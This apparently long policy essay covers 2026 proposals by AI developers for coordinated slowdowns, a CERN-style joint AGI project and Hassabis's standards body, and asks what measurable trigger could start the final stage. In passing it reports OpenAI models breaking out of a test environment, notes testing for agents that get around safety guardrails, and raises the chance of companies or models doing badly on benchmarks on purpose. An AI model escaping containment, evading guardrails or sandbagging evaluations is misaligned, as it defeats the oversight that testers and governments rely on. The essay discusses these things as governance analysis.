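Also in June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments to adopt a system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release. In the terms used for the other proposals, this is a standards body with legal force from the start.

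Amodei proposes an alliance of democracies. Members would share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. They would align their safety rules and defend each other, including with AI-powered drones and classified computing. Each would keep "full authority over its own affairs". He hopes the benefits of membership would gradually draw in other countries, ideally all of them. He doesn't propose that members build AGI together, and the alliance would have a military role, which CERN does not.

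Amodei's plan to first put pressure on China by cutting off its chips is in some tension with the pledge his company published in the same month. A verified pause needs laboratories in several countries to accept checks, and China's consent matters most. The pressure might bring China's government to negotiate, as he seems to hope, but it might equally persuade Chinese leaders that the checks are another way to keep them behind.

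By September, Amodei wanted a slowdown, not only the option of one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", adding that progress would still seem fast. He said AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly the summer, and he wanted to give work on preventing harm time to catch up. Shane Legg described this call as "worth considering".

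Constantin, describing Legg's reply, presents Amodei's proposal as one to slow the release of models. But Amodei's own sentence is about improving models' capabilities more slowly, which a company can't do without changing its laboratory work. On this reading, the proposal would directly affect the final stage, and Legg's cautious interest in it is a little more significant.

Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk also responded favourably. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that the leading company helps to design could easily protect its lead, even if nobody intends this. In November, Amodei (2026) turned to principles for legislation in *We Must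 Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and described steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them. Laws would take at least part of the decision away from the companies, which partly answers Karpf's objection.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, over a thousand employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Their one request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of this work.

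Amodei, Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, signed the statement. The best-known signatories from Google DeepMind were Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads its safety and alignment work. Neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the first 20 people listed, although Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, named Hassabis in her comment as one of the leaders who had publicly supported being able to slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

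OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi quoted OpenAI as believing that AI development may at some point speed up so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". He also cited Andrew Trask's rough estimate, based on LinkedIn employee counts, that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the statement had been out for only a day and an unusual number of senior people had signed it.

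The request leaves out nearly everything a working agreement would need. The signatories don't describe the tools, say what event would prompt their use, or specify how much development should slow. They also don't ask any company to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the language "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that unsettled American AI policy might be the reason.

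thezvi thinks the vagueness was a good choice. People who disagree about whether the world needs a slowdown can still agree to prepare for one, and he doubts that a blunter text would have attracted the same names. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, was less satisfied. If experts disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look foolish if they began by praising the better commutes it could bring.

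The signatories' comments show that they had settled little. Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks developers must coordinate to slow the race if humanity is to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hopes the laboratories will start designing the mechanisms before the government steps in. That could cause legal trouble because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, a problem Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned when he signed.

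The statement is good evidence that many people at these companies, including some who run the research, want the option to slow AI development, though it doesn't show how many would use it. The signatories want an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace, so their signatures aren't support for a joint AGI laboratory.

### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developers

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a text copy of the list, showed 1,134 signatories on the day of publication. Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google, 62 for Meta, and the remaining 18 for other companies.

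Meta's signatories included Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of its AI division, who wrote that AI was advancing at a rate "that our society might not be ready for". Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, also signed. All of the comments were personal, so they don't commit Meta to anything. At least one Microsoft employee, Ben Bariach, is on the list, but that is even weaker evidence of Microsoft's position.

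thezvi found xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, conspicuously missing. Musk's favourable response to Amodei six weeks later suggests that he isn't opposed to slowing down as such. It was a reaction to somebody else's plan, though, and he would need to say what xAI would do before anyone could classify it.

Few employees of Chinese companies would sign a request to the US government, so their near-absence from this list doesn't indicate what they think. Their views matter because American officials cite China as the reason not to slow down. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause because the Chinese won't pause." Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone. Fudan University's interest in Anthropic's essay shows that people in China are following the discussion,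 but a university can't commit a company to stopping a training run.

### Who wants to build AGI together?

| Who and when | What they proposed | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | A government-backed project or a yearly limit on AI progress, plus inspections | Joint project that builds advanced AI, or coordinated slowdown; inspection agency |
| Amodei at Davos, January 2026 | Working things out with Hassabis, once chip sales to China stop | Coordinated slowdown |
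| Anthropic, June 2026 | Slowing or pausing if other developers verifiably do so | Coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Compulsory testing, and an alliance of democracies | Standards body with legal force |
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | An international organisation that can slow development | Coordinated slowdown |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for controlling the pace of automated research | Preparation for a coordinated slowdown |
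| Pachocki, September 2026 | Compulsory safety requirements, with voluntary slowdowns until they exist | Standards body; coordinated slowdown |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Slower improvement in AI capabilities | Coordinated slowdown |

The table lists many proposals for slowing down and only one for a joint project, which OpenAI offered in 2023 as one of two options. This fits the view that most developers now want oversight or a shared way to slow development, and that very few want to build AGI together. None of the 2026 proposals is for a shared safety research institute either, though that would require much less of the companies. The pattern is clear for OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence for Meta, Microsoft and xAI is thin but points the same way, and the question remains open for the Chinese developers.

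Self-interest probably explains part of this. A company that agrees to a slowdown keeps its models, staff and customers, and its rivals have to slow down too. A joint project would require it to hand over its most valuable asset. OpenAI also had much less to give up in May 2023 than it does now.

But the companies' leaders also describe the problem differently. Amodei and Pachocki mainly see a shortage of time, because AI is improving faster than the methods for keeping it safe. A slowdown would help no matter who builds the models. Hassabis also wants more time, but he wants the competing projects to work together too, and a slowdown would leave them separate.

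## How specific are the calls?

An agreement to slow down could be fairly short because it would leave every company intact. Combining rival projects, as Hassabis would like for the final steps to AGI, would require deciding who owns what the companies have built, who runs the combined effort and who pays for it. He has answered few of these questions in public. He published a detailed design in July 2026, but it was for an American body that would test models before companies release them.

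### What a joint project would have to decide

The first question to settle is probably who would join, because the members would decide most of the others. CERN admits only states, but an AGI project would also need the AI companies, which have the best models and employ many of the people who know how to build them. The biggest membership question is whether to include China. A project that included both China and the United States might end the race between them, while one limited to the United States and its allies would be a way for them to win it.

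The members then need a purpose, which could be to study safety, to build AGI, or to build AGI and run it for the world afterwards. Researchers who have to reach AGI before an outside rival can't stop for a year to investigate an odd result, as they could if they were only trying to understand AI.

An AGI project could copy CERN's scale of contributions, which sets how much each member state pays, or it could ask companies to lend their data centres. Borrowing would be quicker to arrange, but a company that could withdraw its machines would have close to a veto over the project.

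Many scientists would presumably be glad to join the collaboration, but those on loan from Google or OpenAI would return knowing each other's trade secrets. AI also does a growing share of AI research, so the members would have to choose whose models to use as researchers. The company that supplied them might gain considerable influence over the work.

A finished model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers a neural network learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The members therefore have to decide who owns the weights, who shares the profits, and how to protect the weights from theft. Protection gets harder as more members join, because more people need access and some governments may insist on keeping their own copy in case the others shut them out.

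Somebody also has to approve each training run and each release. These are separate decisions because a model can do damage before it is released, as OpenAI's models did in July when they broke out of a test environment. If an AGI project used CERN's simple-majority rule, just over half the governments might be able to overrule the safety staff.

The remaining questions are what happens to AI work outside the project and what a departing member may take with it. The second question is more serious for an AGI project than for CERN, because a departing country might take AGI with it rather than some knowledge of particle physics.

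The table shows how far Hassabis's public remarks from 2022 to 2026 about a joint effort address these decisions. "Stated" means he has given at least a general answer, and "implied" means a listener could work out part of one.

| Decision | Mark | What Hassabis has said |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stated | To take the final steps to AGI carefully and scientifically |
| Staff | Stated | The world's best scientists, with philosophers, economists and social scientists |
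| Members | Implied | An international effort that needs governments, companies, academics and civil society; he names no countries |
| Ownership of the models | Implied | Countries could have their own AGI once safe architectures exist |
| Work outside the project | Implied | The whole world has to agree, at least on minimum standards |
| Computing power and funding | Absent | Nothing on who would supply the chips or pay |
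| Profits | Absent | Nothing on how members would divide them |
| Security of model weights | Absent | He opposes publishing AGI research, but describes no protection against theft |
| Approval of training and release | Absent | Nothing on who would vote or who could veto |
| Leaving | Absent | Nothing on notice, or on what a member could take |

These marks are generous, because Hassabis has described the staff only by type, and the idea that countries could have their own AGI afterwards comes from a listener's notes on a podcast. The rows marked "absent" all concern money, security or control, which governments and companies would bargain over hardest. Hassabis has been describing this gathering of scientists for at least four years, and his later descriptions are hardly more detailed than the earlier ones. Two-minute answers on stage leave no room for details such as a voting rule, but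 he has also discussed the idea in long interviews.

### Proposals with more of the design filled in

Researchers have filled in many of the gaps. Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, some of whom worked for Hassabis at DeepMind, proposed an AI Safety Project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would be modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, with a large supply of computing power, its own engineers, and access to the leading models under agreements with their developers. Experts from around the world would work out how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. The project wouldn't have to be a treaty organisation like CERN, and it would draw on expertise in companies and civil society.

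The Safety Project leaves the models with the companies, so it avoids most of the hard decisions, such as how to divide the profits from AGI and how to vote on its release. The companies do have to let outsiders examine their models, which are their most valuable property, and Ho and colleagues recognised that security worries might make them reluctant. They assigned the development and sharing of powerful AI to a separate institution, a public-private partnership they called the Frontier AI Collaborative.

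Three months after the paper came out, Hassabis told the Guardian that he wanted a CERN for AI safety, so he may have had something like the Safety Project in mind. If so, DeepMind staff had already done a fair amount of the design work. But by 2024 he was using the comparison for AGI itself, and the Safety Project isn't a design for that.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). They proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else's advanced AI development, while work on narrower systems would continue as before. The consortium would focus on safety, keep its work highly secure and distribute the benefits fairly among signatories.

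MAGIC proposes a moratorium on AGI work outside the project, a subject on which Hassabis is vague. If the moratorium held, the project's researchers could take as long as they liked. If it didn't, the result might be worse than today's race, because the careful people would be working slowly inside the project while people willing to break the ban moved faster. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately set aside whether governments would accept a moratorium and what rules would enforce it, though these are the parts of the plan most likely to fail.

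Brundage, also one of Ho's co-authors, is less specific than this about membership but more specific about the order of work. He proposes secure hardware first, then a safety plan, then greater capabilities, and each step could be a condition for starting the next. Members who couldn't agree on a safety plan would find that out before they had built anything valuable enough to fight over. This would help less if the project grew out of existing companies, because they would bring very capable models with them from the start.

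The researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a narrower membership in a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI. The United States and its allies would jointly carry out frontier training runs in a public-private partnership, with investment in stages. Staging suits a project whose costs are hard to predict, because partners can commit to a smaller effort and see whether the arrangement works before deciding about a larger one. It also gives them regular chances to drop out, which makes joining easier but the partnership less dependable.

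Belfield would combine this with controls on chips. A country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. This would give outsiders a practical reason to accept the rules, whereas MAGIC's moratorium mostly just forbids them to compete. The method works only while the partners control the supply of chips, and China's government would probably see it as another attempt to hold the country back.

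Another proposal, "Plan A", appeared shortly before Hassabis's July 2026 essay. Semafor attributed it to some influential researchers and described it as combining international collaboration with a coordinated delay. Hassabis's Davos answer also included a pause and joint work, though he never explained how one would lead to the other.

Hassabis could adopt any of these designs, or parts of several. They differ so much on who takes part and what everyone else may do that his wish for something like CERN barely indicates which one he would accept.

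### The standards body in the July essay

Hassabis gave far more detail about the standards body he proposed on 14 July 2026. The proposal was also a response to a more immediate problem. A month earlier, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to initially limit GPT-5.6 to partners vetted by the government. Hassabis called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview with Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other laboratory leaders and European officials before he published the proposal.

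The United States would set up the body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. The industry would pay for expensive computers and first-rate technical staff. The board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, which publishes models for anyone to use. In the interview, Hassabis added that he wanted a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

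The body would use benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, to set the thresholds that define a Frontier Lab. Models below the thresholds, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

Benchmarks can detect improvements in algorithms, which a count of chips can't. But they require a model to test, so a company could finish training an extremely dangerous system before the body had any formal reason to examine it. Companies might also be tempted to do badly on the benchmarks to stay exempt. Hassabis thinks qualifying would carry prestige, which may be enough to discourage this while the body's testing is voluntary. Prestige seems less likely to be enough once a poor result in that testing can keep a product off the market.

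Hassabis proposes that Frontier Labs "be encouraged" to publish technical details of their models, maintain strong cybersecurity, vet key employees and put enough resources into safety research, whether or not they have a model under review. The security measures are the closest he comes to saying how a company should protect its model weights, and they would apply to each company separately.

In Hassabis's wording, the voluntary reviews would take place "up to 30 days before release". Kahn, writing in Fortune, gives this as at least 30 days. Read literally, Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, so a company could hand over its model a week before launch and still comply. A week may be enough to run a fixed set of tests, but probably not to investigate any strange results.

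The body would test for dangerous abilities and deception, and look for AI agents trying to get around their safety guardrails. It would also check whether developers put digital watermarks on AI-generated images and whether a model's written reasoning stays readable to people. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security matters.

Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter at first. The companies would help design the early versions, which is convenient but risky, because a developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them. He therefore wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests and encourage outside auditors to develop more. This is one of the better parts of the plan, and it shows that he can be precise about how an institution would work.

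Hassabis gives no date for making the tests compulsory, and doesn't say who would judge whether they had proved "effective and robust". He also doesn't mention a deadline for the body's decision or a way to appeal it. The Trump administration's handling of Anthropic in June suggests that companies would want both.

The essay addresses the final steps to AGI most directly in part of one sentence, which says that if the situation were serious enough, the body could step up its role, including by "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, how much the labs would slow down, for how long, or what would happen to a lab that refused. To verify a slowdown, the body would need to know what was happening inside the companies' data centres, but the rest of the essay gives it access only to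 models that are nearly ready for release.

Internationally, the plan relies on the American market. The rules could apply to any frontier model, wherever its developer is based and whether or not the weights are public. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why rivals such as China would heed an American body. Kahn suggests that other countries could come to rely on its decisions, as many already rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's when they approve medicines. But he points out that a government building a model for its own army wouldn't care about selling it to Americans. A military project could therefore reach AGI without submitting a model for testing.

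### How others received it

The essay drew favorable reactions in its first week. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, endorsed the idea, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman called it "thoughtful", and Musk thought it was a good starting point for discussion. Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, told people it had merit and would be better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. Kahn, who collected these reactions, considered the plan politically astute because it starts out voluntary and costs taxpayers little.

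By then the administration was reportedly considering a similar body. Bloomberg's sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for one under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Outside experts also seemed to expect quick action. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) responded to the essay as though the main work left was to get the design right. Two of the three had been senior AI officials in government, one at the National Security Agency.

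Axios noted that Amodei wanted the government to be able to block releases from the first day, without a voluntary stage. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now leads the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary stage. But he wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, along with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards. Hassabis's essay gives an end goal but no timetable, so Bengio's objection seems right.

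Other critics looked at how FINRA has worked in practice. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled nobody, though SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label.

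SLCG's finding covers one rule in one industry, and the firm advises people who bring lawsuits over investments, so it may be inclined to think FINRA too lenient. The general worry still applies to AI, perhaps more strongly. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, so it can risk annoying any one of them. An AI body might depend on three or four companies and would be in serious trouble if one stopped paying. A board with an independent majority would help, though independent members can't do much without a budget.

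Smaller companies had a different complaint. In September Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest companies writing them. The exemption for models below the threshold partly addresses this objection, but it would be less reassuring to a company that hoped to cross the threshold later and would then face a test written by its competitors.

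### From the essay to the Standards Authority

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body to be running "before year-end". By mid-September, two months after his proposal, OpenAI had confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The idea was less well received in Washington. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that predictions of AI destroying humanity were "not grounded on science". Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". The White House had drafted an executive order for a body with federal oversight, but it didn't win enough support inside the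 administration.

The companies decided to go ahead without the government. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of that report, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

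The working group planned to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and certify independent auditors. It also wanted to spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. It hadn't decided whether the new body would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex models. The center had also lost its director in July, who had been in the job for about three months.

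| Feature | Hassabis's essay, July 2026 | The companies' plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government oversight | Federal | None |
| Who runs the tests | The body, with federal agencies and National Laboratories | Undecided |
| Power to keep a model off the US market | Yes, once the tests have proved themselves | Enforcement powers not set out |
| Who takes part | Any lab whose models pass the thresholds | Membership undecided; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |
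| Coordinated slowdown | Possible if the situation is serious enough | Not among the reported functions |
| Launch | Before the end of 2026 | End of 2026 or early 2027 |

The loss of federal oversight matters most, because compulsory testing depends on it. Three companies can't stop a fourth from selling a model in the United States. Competition law may stop them from agreeing on a slowdown by themselves. Official supervision might have made such an agreement easier. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that Bill Gates had said the week before that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI.

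The group was considering candidates for chief executive, chair or scientific adviser, including Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. It was also considering Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as scientific advisers. Nobody had yet contacted some of the candidates. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry safety group, doubted that the new body would solve much and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another institution.

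The body apparently didn't exist yet in early December 2026. The latest reports date from late September, when it had no chief executive, no settled membership and no decision on whether it would do any testing. If it opens in the last weeks of the year, it will meet Hassabis's target date but be a much weaker organisation than the one he described.

### Does the larger idea need a blueprint?

The essay addresses many more of the decisions a joint project has to make than the CERN remarks do. Hassabis says who would take part, who would pay, what kind of staff the body needs, how a model would gain approval for release and which developers would be exempt. He does not discuss who would own the models and profits, because each company would keep its own. Apart from the brief mention of a slowdown, he leaves the approval of training runs to the companies. His detailed plan is for testing the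 models of separate companies. Near the end he calls for "bringing the best minds together", much as he did at Davos, but he proposes no joint laboratory or other institution where they would work.

A supporter could reply that the calls don't need to be detailed yet, because politicians normally agree to cooperate first and officials then spend years on voting rules and budgets. CERN began this way. In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi got UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, to support regional research laboratories in general terms. European governments set up a provisional council in 1952 and signed the convention in 1953. If Rabi had arrived with a finished treaty, he might have given each government something to object to.

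What happened to the standards body gives this reply some support. Hassabis designed it carefully, but many of the details were dropped within ten weeks because the White House wouldn't back them. More detail wouldn't have changed Zuckerberg's mind. A full plan for a joint AGI laboratory, with a list of members and a formula for sharing profits, might have lost its details even sooner.

But Hassabis, unlike the physicists of 1950, thinks he is working to a deadline. He wrote in July that AGI was "probably only a few short years away". CERN took three years to negotiate, on a much less contentious subject, and talks of that length could use up all the time he expects to have. Because the essay made a definite proposal, Altman, Musk and Sacks could respond to it, Bengio could point out that it lacked a timetable, and three companies had something to start building from. Hassabis's remarks about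 CERN have drawn applause and some scepticism, but they are not yet specific enough to negotiate over.

He could change that in a page. The most useful additions would be whether China has to be a member, whether work outside the project would stop, and whether Google would contribute its models and computers. Other developers could then say whether they would join.

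## When would the final stage begin, and who would decide?

Hassabis wants the collaboration to begin when AGI is close, but he hasn't said how anyone would know that it is. A plan like this needs a trigger, a condition agreed in advance that would require every company to stop working alone at the same time. Without one, each company has to judge for itself, and the leading company will probably find reasons to think AGI is still some way off.

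The collaboration needs a trigger to mark the start of the final stage, perhaps years before AGI is reached. A definition of AGI marks only the end of that stage, but it is still needed, because people who disagree about what AGI is are unlikely to agree that it is two years away.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's definition of AGI may be the easiest to satisfy. Axios describes it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, so a system could qualify while still failing at things most people find simple. Hassabis requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, so one lasting gap would disqualify a system. Shane Legg sets a lower standard than Hassabis with "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental task an ordinary person can, without matching the best human scientists or artists.

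Hassabis has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, which Kanchwala describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This seems a good test of originality but a bad trigger for the final stage. Nearly every human would fail it, so a system that passed would be well past the point when a careful collaboration should have begun. The test also needs its own training run. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training data.

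The definitions conflicted publicly in September 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work. Over the following days, Axios reported, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived. According to Constantin, the DeepMind Institute wrote in its launch essay that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though it expected those gaps to close soon.

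Both sides could be right by their own definitions, but only under Hassabis's would a collaboration still have time to begin before AGI.

Hassabis's definition could also trigger the final stage too late. An AI could become better than people at AI research while still failing at some of those basic tasks. It wouldn't be AGI by his definition, but recursive self-improvement could already be under way at the company that owned it, and outside scientists would no longer be able to examine each step slowly.

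### What the forecasts imply

In May 2026, Hassabis broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. By October he expected it within two to three years and said he was "updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so the size of the shift is uncertain. On 25 November, Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

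CERN took about three years to negotiate, so the table counts back three years from each date.

| Definition | When AGI would arrive | Latest start for three years of talks |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | September 2026, if those who spoke of its arrival were right | September 2023 |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Probably by the end of 2027 | End of 2024 |
| Full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | October 2028 to October 2029 | October 2025 to October 2026 |

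All of these starting dates have passed. Hassabis would probably not dispute this. He said in the April 2026 podcast that the field was already in the latter stages, so by his own account the time for the collaboration had come.

AI executives' recent forecasts have been more accurate than you would expect if they simply always thought AGI was close. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Applying that pattern to a three-year forecast is a guess, but it suggests that Hassabis's forecast could be a few years too early without being badly wrong.

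Parties could use a forecast as the trigger, and OpenAI's Charter gives the example of a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But forecasts can change within months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They mean a system that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given such a system a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. A company that didn't want to start the final stage could also cite a different forecaster.

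### Things an outsider could measure

The most widely watched measure is the length of task that AI can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the evaluator METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed human experts on mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they called the model's time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and have reached up to 27 hours for public models, on tasks with checkable answers.

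The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks really take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, such an error would move the date of a trigger by just over four months, which is tolerable for a treaty that takes years.

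It is less clear that models able to complete long tasks on a test can also complete them at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an estimate of the time horizon with data OpenAI and Google have published on AI inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimate for September was 26.7 hours, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes Naam derived for OpenAI. Some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are, but a lot of them would have to be impossible to explain the whole gap.

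A trigger based on task length might go off while AI still had poor judgement about what research to do, though that may be acceptable in a warning signal. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI also found that faster progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and companies can therefore train models intensively.

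A company could delay the trigger quite easily by keeping its best model in-house, since METR's update covers public models. As with the benchmarks in Hassabis's July plan, companies could also do badly on the tasks on purpose. Or they could train on similar tasks to impress customers, which could set the trigger off too early.

The share of AI research that AI does is closer to what worries people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

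Anthropic's percentage is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that somebody chose to hand to an agent. A treaty that set the trigger at 50 percent would have to specify one measure and get every company to count the same way. Each company also grades itself, in Anthropic's case with ratings from its own models. A high figure now mostly helps a company because it impresses investors, but that would change once it obliged the company to stop. A company could then keep its share down by leaving a person nominally in charge of each project.

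### A threshold that already exists

Companies also set capability thresholds, levels at which they promise to take extra care. OpenAI has described one loosely, saying the whole field might decide to slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has a more exact one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic says it will have reached "dramatic acceleration" when its models' capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research rather than, say, more computing power.

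This threshold is about as precise as any yet proposed, but it was still hard to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the confidential version of its risk report, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

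In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR published its own assessment the same week. Most of the team judged that in October Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. Their main statistical estimate was 1.9 times, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on an assumption about how difficult the test questions were, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

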